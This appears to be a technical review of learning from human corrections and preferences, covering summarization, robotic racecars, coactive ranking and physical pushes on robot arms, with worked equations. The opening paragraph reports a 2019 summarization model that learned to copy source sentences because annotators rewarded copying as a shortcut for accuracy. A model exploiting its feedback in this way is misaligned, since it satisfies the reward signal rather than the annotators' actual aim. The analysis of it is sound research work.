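Summarization experiments from 2019 show that a consistent bias among human annotators can strongly affect what a model learns. Ziegler and colleagues told annotators to reject summaries containing information not in the original text. Checking this takes time unless the summary copies whole sentences, and some annotators seem to have used copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy. The trained model learned to copy. For news articles, 98% of its sentences came straight from the source. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. They even preferred the article's first three sentences to the human summary 89% of the time.

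Agreement among annotators would not have revealed the problem. On the Reddit posts, they agreed with one another more often (46%) than with the authors (38%), as one would expect if many of them shared a standard that the authors did not. Estimating a flip rate from their disagreements would have meant counting the shortcut as correct and the careful answers as noise.

Ziegler and colleagues doubted that collecting and averaging more labels would solve such problems. They proposed asking annotators to describe what is wrong with a summary or suggest a correction. Annotators who disagree about which of two faults is worse may still agree that both exist.

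## Corrections treated as losses on a simulated racecar

A correction tells an agent how to change what it has just done. It can be a better action, a push, or an instruction such as "slower". In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021), Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa want a robot to learn from all of these with one algorithm, because different people and tasks call for different kinds of feedback. They class the method of Christiano and colleagues as learning from noisy binary preferences, one of several kinds of feedback. Their own method turns each piece of feedback into a loss for every action the robot could have taken, and the robot learns to keep the running total low, without needing a probability that an answer is wrong.

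### A loss for every action

At each step the robot observes a state and chooses an action. The annotator has a cost C(*a*) in mind for every action in that state, but the robot never sees these costs. One piece of feedback gives only a little information about C, so Schmittle's group replace C with a pseudo-loss ℓ(*a*), which they can calculate for all actions from the feedback alone.

For a preference, the pseudo-loss depends on how similar the actions are. A list of numbers φ(*a*), called features, describes each action. If the annotator prefers action $a^+$ to action $a^-$, the pseudo-loss of any action is its distance from the preferred one minus its distance from the rejected one:

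$$\ell(a)=\lVert\varphi(a)-\varphi(a^+)\rVert-\lVert\varphi(a)-\varphi(a^-)\rVert$$

Suppose there are three actions with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 3, and the annotator prefers 1 to 3.

| Feature of the action | Distance from the preferred action | Distance from the rejected action | Pseudo-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The annotator never saw the action with feature 0, but their answer puts it level with the preferred action and above the rejected one. In the 2017 method, the reward model learns which behaviours count as similar, whereas here the designer decides this in advance by choosing the features and their units. If one feature is in centimetres and another in metres, the first will dominate the distances.

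The method adds wrong answers to the sum along with correct ones. If nine answers rank 1 above 3 and one says the opposite, the totals for the three actions are −16, −16 and 16, so the mistake only cancels one correct answer. This requires no estimate of the error rate. But if six of the ten answers are wrong, the totals change sign, and the method cannot detect the error.

### The bound and the update

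The policy scores each action by a weighted sum of its features, *w*·φ(*a*), and picks the action with the highest score. Training has to find weights *w* for which the chosen action has a low pseudo-loss. Gradient descent can't minimise this loss directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the chosen action the same, and at some point abruptly switches it. Schmittle and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound on the pseudo-loss that changes smoothly enough to have a useful gradient.

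Let $a_w$ be the action that the policy chooses and $a^*$ the action with the lowest pseudo-loss. Then

$$\ell(a_w)\;\le\;\ell(a_w)+w\cdot[\varphi(a_w)-\varphi(a^*)]\;\le\;\max_a\big\{\ell(a)+w\cdot[\varphi(a)-\varphi(a^*)]\big\}$$

The first step holds because the policy chose $a_w$, so *w*·φ($a_w$) is at least as large as *w*·φ($a^*$) and the added term can't be negative. The second holds because the maximum over all actions is at least as large as the value for any one of them. The expression on the right is a hinge loss, the kind used to train support vector machines. It is convex in *w*, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

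To reduce it, the learner finds the action $\tilde a$ that attains the maximum and takes a step of size η:

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w-\eta\,[\varphi(\tilde a)-\varphi(a^*)]$$

The order of the two feature vectors determines the direction of the update. The paper's general formula for the bound reverses them, apparently by mistake, but a later equation has them in the order used here. In the example with three actions, when *w* = 0, the maximum is at the rejected action, whose feature is 3. With the preferred action, whose feature is 1, as $a^*$ and a step size of 0.5, the update gives *w* = 0 − 0.5 × (3 − 1) = −1. The policy then scores the three actions 0, −1 and −3, and no longer chooses the rejected one. If the vectors were reversed, *w* would become +1 and the policy would still choose the rejected action.

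After the correct update, the policy chooses the action with feature 0, which the annotator never saw and may not want. If they don't want it, they have to give further feedback, but in this example feedback alone would not be enough, because a policy with one weight can only favour the largest or smallest value of the feature, never the middle one. The designer would also have to add a second feature, such as the square of the first.

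### How good a correction has to be

The guarantee bounds regret, the total extra cost of the robot's actions compared with the best ones. Standard online learning algorithms, which update after every piece of feedback, keep regret measured in pseudo-losses from growing faster than the square root of the number of corrections *T*, so the average regret per correction falls towards zero. But the robot is supposed to do well on the annotator's true cost, and a bound on pseudo-losses is useful only if the feedback is related to that cost.

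Schmittle and colleagues make this connection with a number α between 0 and 1. They assume that each correction closes at least a fraction α of the gap between what the robot did and the best it could have done. If *a* is the robot's action and $\bar a$ the corrected one, then

$$C(a)-C(\bar a)\;\ge\;\alpha\,[\,C(a)-C(a_{\text{best}})\,]$$

Suppose the robot's action has a cost of 10 and the best action has a cost of 2. With α = 0.25, the corrected action must have a cost of at most 8. The annotator only has to point out a noticeably better action and doesn't need to know the best one.

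The bound on true regret is the bound on pseudo-losses divided by α, so it is four times as large when corrections close only a quarter of the gap as when they are perfect. The bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, so guaranteeing the same average regret takes sixteen times as many of these weaker corrections.

This assumption allows for weak corrections but not for wrong ones. If the annotator pushes the robot towards an action with a cost of 11, the left side of the inequality is −1 and the right side is 8α, so no positive α satisfies it. One such correction among thousands breaks the assumption, since the same α has to hold for all of them. If the robot already acts perfectly, the gap is zero, and any correction that makes its behaviour worse violates the inequality.

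A designer also can't calculate α in a real project, because it depends on the true costs of the robot's action, the corrected action and the best action. A designer who knew these costs wouldn't need corrections. The robot can learn without α, which appears only in the proof and not in the learning algorithm. But without its value, the designer can use the bound to see how regret grows with *T*, not how large it will be.

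### Coactive learning and its slack term

The same condition is central to coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims developed for search engines and recommendation services in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012). Schmittle and colleagues cite the journal version, *Coactive Learning* (2015). A coactive learning system presents a result, such as a ranking of web pages, and the user's behaviour reveals a somewhat better one. If someone clicks on the second and fourth results, the system infers that they would prefer a ranking with those two at the top.

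The learning rule, called the preference perceptron, adds the features of the improved result to the weights and subtracts those of the result the system presented. This is the same step as in the racecar paper if η is 1 and if the improved result has the lowest pseudo-loss and the presented one attains the maximum.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether clicks lead to better rankings. They used recordings of 16 students who had each answered ten questions using Google, and five assessors had ranked the resulting pages. The ranking inferred from the clicks was better than the original for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the other cases the two rankings were identical, because the student had clicked only on the top result or on nothing. For two thirds of the students, the experimenters had altered the results by reversing the top ten or swapping the first two,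 and the clicks remained accurate. About one in ten corrections from these real users therefore made the ranking worse, which the strict form of the α assumption rules out.

Coactive learning deals with this by adding a slack term ξ to the condition. In terms of utility *U*, which is higher for better results, it becomes

$$U(\bar y)-U(y)\;\ge\;\alpha\,[\,U(y^*)-U(y)\,]-\xi$$

Here *y* is what the system presented, $\bar y$ the user's improvement and $y^*$ the best possible result. The slack is whatever amount makes the inequality true. Suppose the system's result is worth 4, the best is worth 10 and α is 0.5. An improvement to 7 needs no slack. One that only reaches 5 needs a slack of 2, and a "correction" that lowers the value to 3 needs a slack of 4. Any feedback at all satisfies the condition with enough slack, so the question becomes how much of it there is. The average regret after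 *T* rounds is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t\;+\;\frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where *R* is the maximum length of a feature vector and $w_*$ are the user's true weights. The second term vanishes as corrections accumulate. The first is the average slack divided by α, and it need not vanish. If one correction in ten is like the last example and the others need no slack, it stays at 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, however long the system learns.

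The bound holds for every value of α at once, so the choice of α affects only how corrections are counted. A lower α lets more of the weak corrections pass without slack but gives each wrong one more weight in the bound. With α = 0.1, the slack for the wrong correction falls from 4 to 1.6, but the first term of the bound doubles to 1.6.

In an experiment with ranking data from Yahoo, regret did level off above zero. The simulated user followed relevance labels that people had given to web pages, and no set of weights could reproduce these labels exactly. The slack came from the linear model rather than from anyone's mistakes, but the bound is the same in either case. When the simulated user's preferences did fit the model, regret went towards zero, and regret with α = 0.1 was much less than ten times the regret with α = 1. The factor of 1/α is pessimistic because the weak corrections were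 often better than α = 0.1 required.

### A budget for errors instead of a probability

A probability model, such as the assumption that one answer in ten is random, changes training by reducing the influence of answers that contradict a confident prediction. The α condition and the slack term do not affect training, so a surprising correction moves the weights by the same rule as any other. They bound the damage afterwards by adding up how far the corrections fell short.

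The slack bound has the advantage of assuming nothing about where the errors come from, so it holds even if the annotator makes all the mistakes in one kind of situation, or makes them on purpose. A random-answer rate, by contrast, describes mistakes that are independent and favour neither option, and it misleads the learner when they aren't. But because the bound is so general, it can be true and still useless. If an annotator consistently corrects towards the wrong standard, every round adds slack, and the robot may well do badly forever without violating the bound.

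The two approaches differ less under a third version of coactive learning, which requires corrections to help only on average. Suppose the gap to the best action is 6, nine corrections in ten gain 3, and the tenth loses 3. The average gain is 2.4, so the condition holds with α = 0.4 and no slack. Random mistakes then only slow learning.

As the robot improves, however, this stops working if the mistakes stay the same size. With a gap of 0.3, a correct correction can gain at most 0.3, so nine of them no longer make up for one that loses 3. The average is then negative, slack comes back, and regret is no longer guaranteed to keep falling. This problem doesn't arise if the mistakes shrink along with the gap, as errors from hesitating between similar actions do. Slips don't shrink this way, because a person who bumps into the robot arm can do just as much harm on the last day of training as on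 the first.

### The racecar experiments

Schmittle and colleagues tested their method on a small robotic racecar learning a household navigation task. The car chose among 64 actions in each of three environments, and programs served as the annotators. The program gave a better action for action feedback, chose between two actions for preference feedback, and described the desired change for semantic feedback.

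Action feedback needed the fewest corrections, as one would expect, since naming one of 64 actions can convey up to six bits and a choice between two conveys at most one. The pseudo-losses also fit this result. In the example with three actions, the preference left the actions with features 0 and 1 tied. If the annotator had instead named the action with feature 1 as the right one, and the pseudo-loss were the distance from it, the three losses would have been 1, 0 and 2, and only that action would have had the lowest loss.

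Neither preference nor semantic feedback consistently outperformed the other, so the experiments give no general reason to choose one over the other. Counting corrections also makes action feedback look better than it should, because a program instantly finds a good action among 64, while a person has to think about it. Akrour and colleagues had ranked correcting an agent as requiring more expertise than choosing between two attempts.

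Schmittle's group then added noise to the feedback, with a standard deviation of up to 2, and concluded that the robot can learn quickly from a variety of noisy feedback. A standard deviation is hard to compare with a flip rate because its effect depends on how different the options are. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2 on the difference in cost between two actions, an annotator picks the worse one 31% of the time when the difference is 1, about 2% of the time when it is 4, and practically never when it is 10. This kind of noise represents hesitation, so the test provides little evidence about slips.

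The set-up also suits the method because the learner can calculate a pseudo-loss for each of the 64 actions after every correction. The simulated robots in the 2017 paper could choose from an unlimited number of torques, so finding the maximum in the hinge bound would itself require a search.

### Corrections read as comparisons

A correction can also be treated as a comparison, which is the reverse of converting comparisons into losses. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) interpret almost every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, including some the person never saw. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it continue. The paper extends the Bradley-Terry formula to any number of options and includes the same rationality constant β as B-Pref.

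Jeon and colleagues fit corrections into this scheme in two ways. They treat an improved path supplied by the person as a comparison between that path and the robot's own. They model a push on the arm as a choice from all possible pushes, since the person could have pushed in any direction and with any force.

The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same correction. Suppose the robot's path is worth 0 under some candidate reward, and the available pushes would lead to paths worth 1, 2 and 3. The person gives the push that leads to the path worth 1.

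| Reading of the correction | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the robot's own path | 73% | 95% |
| Choice from all three pushes and no push | 9% | 0.2% |

The push supports the candidate reward when treated as a comparison, because it is what we would expect under that reward. But if we treat it as a choice from all pushes, it is surprising that the person didn't choose a better one, and this counts against the reward. The α condition is closer to the comparison, since a push that closes a third of the gap satisfies it regardless of why the person stopped there. The comparison is the safer reading for people who nudge a robot in roughly the right direction. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an implicit set of options is risky because the designer may get it wrong.

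They also derive their probability formula in a way that resembles the α condition. The formula gives the distribution with the fewest added assumptions for a person whose choices fall short of the best by a given amount on average, and a larger shortfall means a lower β. The α condition also limits the shortfall, but it sets the limit in relation to the size of the gap and doesn't specify how the person's errors are distributed.

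Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained reward models on corrections with the same cross-entropy loss that the 2017 paper used for clips, counting the corrected segment as the winner and the original as the loser. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and highway driving, with 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps. To produce a correction, they ran an expert policy from the state where the original segment began.

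The researchers kept a correction only if it earned a higher return than the original, so every correction in the dataset was an improvement before they added noise. Nobody could filter people's corrections this way, because the true return is unknown. The experiment therefore shows only that corrections can train good policies when all of them are improvements before noise is added. No single kind of feedback was best in every environment, and several matched or beat comparisons, depending on the environment.

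Rewards learned from corrections resembled the true reward less than those learned from most other feedback. Metz and colleagues attribute this to the way corrections depend on the expert policy. The winning segment in every pair comes from the expert, so the network can predict which segment wins by learning to recognise expert behaviour, without learning how much better one mediocre segment is than another. A policy trained on such a reward can still do well, and in these experiments a reward's similarity to the true reward was a poor predictor of the policy's performance.

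Moderate noise sometimes improved the policies, particularly with corrections, even though it made the learned reward less accurate. The group suspect that the noise works like label smoothing and makes the model focus on pairs that differ clearly, but they did not test this. The 10% in the 2017 experiments was the random-answer rate assumed in the reward model, but the group describe it as the share of synthetic labels that were switched.

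A correction in words can also become a comparison. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), Yang, Jun and colleagues had people watch one robot movement and type how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove". A network trained on descriptions of differences between movements represents movements and sentences as vectors in the same space. Adding the sentence's vector to the movement's vector represents an improved movement that exists only as a vector, and the reward model learns to prefer this improved movement to the original.

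Yang and colleagues learn more from each sentence by considering what else the person could have typed. Someone who mentions the stove presumably cares more about it than about speed, so the model also learns to prefer the requested improvement to those that other sentences would have produced. In simulations, the two kinds of comparison together worked better than either alone.

They compared the method with ordinary comparisons in a study where ten people taught a robot to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan. Questionnaire scores were 23.9% higher on average for typed corrections, and each query took 11.3% less time, including typing, because people had to watch only one movement. Nine of the ten were satisfied with the efficiency of typed corrections, and one with that of comparisons. For convenience, six were satisfied with typed corrections and eight with comparisons.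 The sample was small, and ratings of the robot's behaviour fell between the fifth and tenth typed correction, which the group can explain only tentatively.

### Pushing a robot arm

Robots that work next to people have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance and returned to their original path once the person let go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argue that the push contains information about how the robot should do its task. The true objective has parameters the robot can't see, and each push is an observation about them.

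A push changes the arm's position at one moment, so the robot first has to work out how the push should affect the rest of the movement. As Jeon and colleagues describe the method, the robot bends its planned path smoothly through the new position, keeping both ends fixed. It can then compare the bent path with the original and adjust its estimate of the objective.

The bent path differs from the original in many respects at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of someone dragging a robot arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. A rule that adds the difference in features to the weights will reward all of these changes, although the person cared about only one.

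None of this counts as an error in coactive learning, because the new path is better and so the correction satisfies the α condition with no slack. But the robot still learns something false about table edges. The bound only guarantees that later corrections will eventually fix this. Until then, the robot may behave strangely wherever the table edge matters, and people have to correct it again.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this unintended learning. They note that people's pushes are often noisy, and they make learning more efficient by reducing the unintended part. An earlier remedy, described in the review by Ngui and colleagues, was to update only the weight of the feature that changed most. This helps if people correct one thing at a time and the features have comparable units. Other methods in the review track how uncertain the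 weights are, or estimate whether any of the robot's known features can explain the push. If none can, the robot should learn little from it. This check guards against corrections that the model can't represent more directly than a random-answer rate does.

A person may first have to push a robot arm away from its goal to get it around an obstacle. Judged alone, that push makes things worse and breaks the α condition, but the whole series of pushes may be an excellent correction. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore infers the reward weights from an ordered series of pushes. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) trains one reward model on demonstrations, corrections and preferences together.

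Ngui and colleagues propose removing the ambiguity by having people correct the scene instead of the robot. The robot repeats the same movement while the person moves the objects until the movement is acceptable. Only the object's position has changed, so only the object can explain the correction. In one test, a cup stood next to a laptop and the robot had to avoid only the laptop. When the corrections moved the arm away from both objects, none of the four models learned which one mattered. When the corrections moved the laptop instead, one model, which represents every object by its position relative to the robot's hand, learned roughly the right area to avoid. Two others avoided too wide an area, and the fourth still did not connect the rule with the laptop. The researchers made all the corrections themselves and did not test how other people would edit a scene.

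In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), Wang used 876 corrections that 120 people had given to a robot arm moving objects. Wang treated each correction as a preference for the corrected movement over the planned one, without assuming that the correction was the best possible. The method also uses when the person stepped in. If people intervene once they find the robot's behaviour unacceptable, that behaviour presumably became worse from step to step until then, so each step before the intervention should be worth slightly more than the next.

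How the comparisons were formed made a large difference. Wang tested how well the person's intended goal for the object could be recovered from the learned values, using a mismatch score where zero means perfect agreement. Comparing the two whole movements once gave a mismatch of 0.70. Dividing both into 30 matching moments and comparing them moment by moment reduced it to 0.07. But these 30 comparisons come from one decision by one person, so if the correction was a mistake, they are likely to be wrong together. Training also used the true goal as a target, so the result does not show that corrections alone would have been enough to recover it.

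The timing was more useful for predicting when people would intervene. Values learned from the steps before the correction had an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for values learned from the moment-by-moment comparisons. Values learned from both sources together did well on both tests, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

Wang divides the difference between two values by a constant of 0.1, which is meant to represent noise in the preferences, and converts the result into a probability with a Gaussian curve. The constant doesn't fix an error rate, because the network can learn values on any scale. If the constant were ten times as large, the network could learn values ten times as large and predict the same probabilities. The Gaussian curve, like the one that Wilson and colleagues used, also barely allows for mistakes on clear pairs.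 The study used the learned values only to predict goals and interventions, not to control the arm, so it can't show whether a robot that learned from these corrections would need fewer of them.
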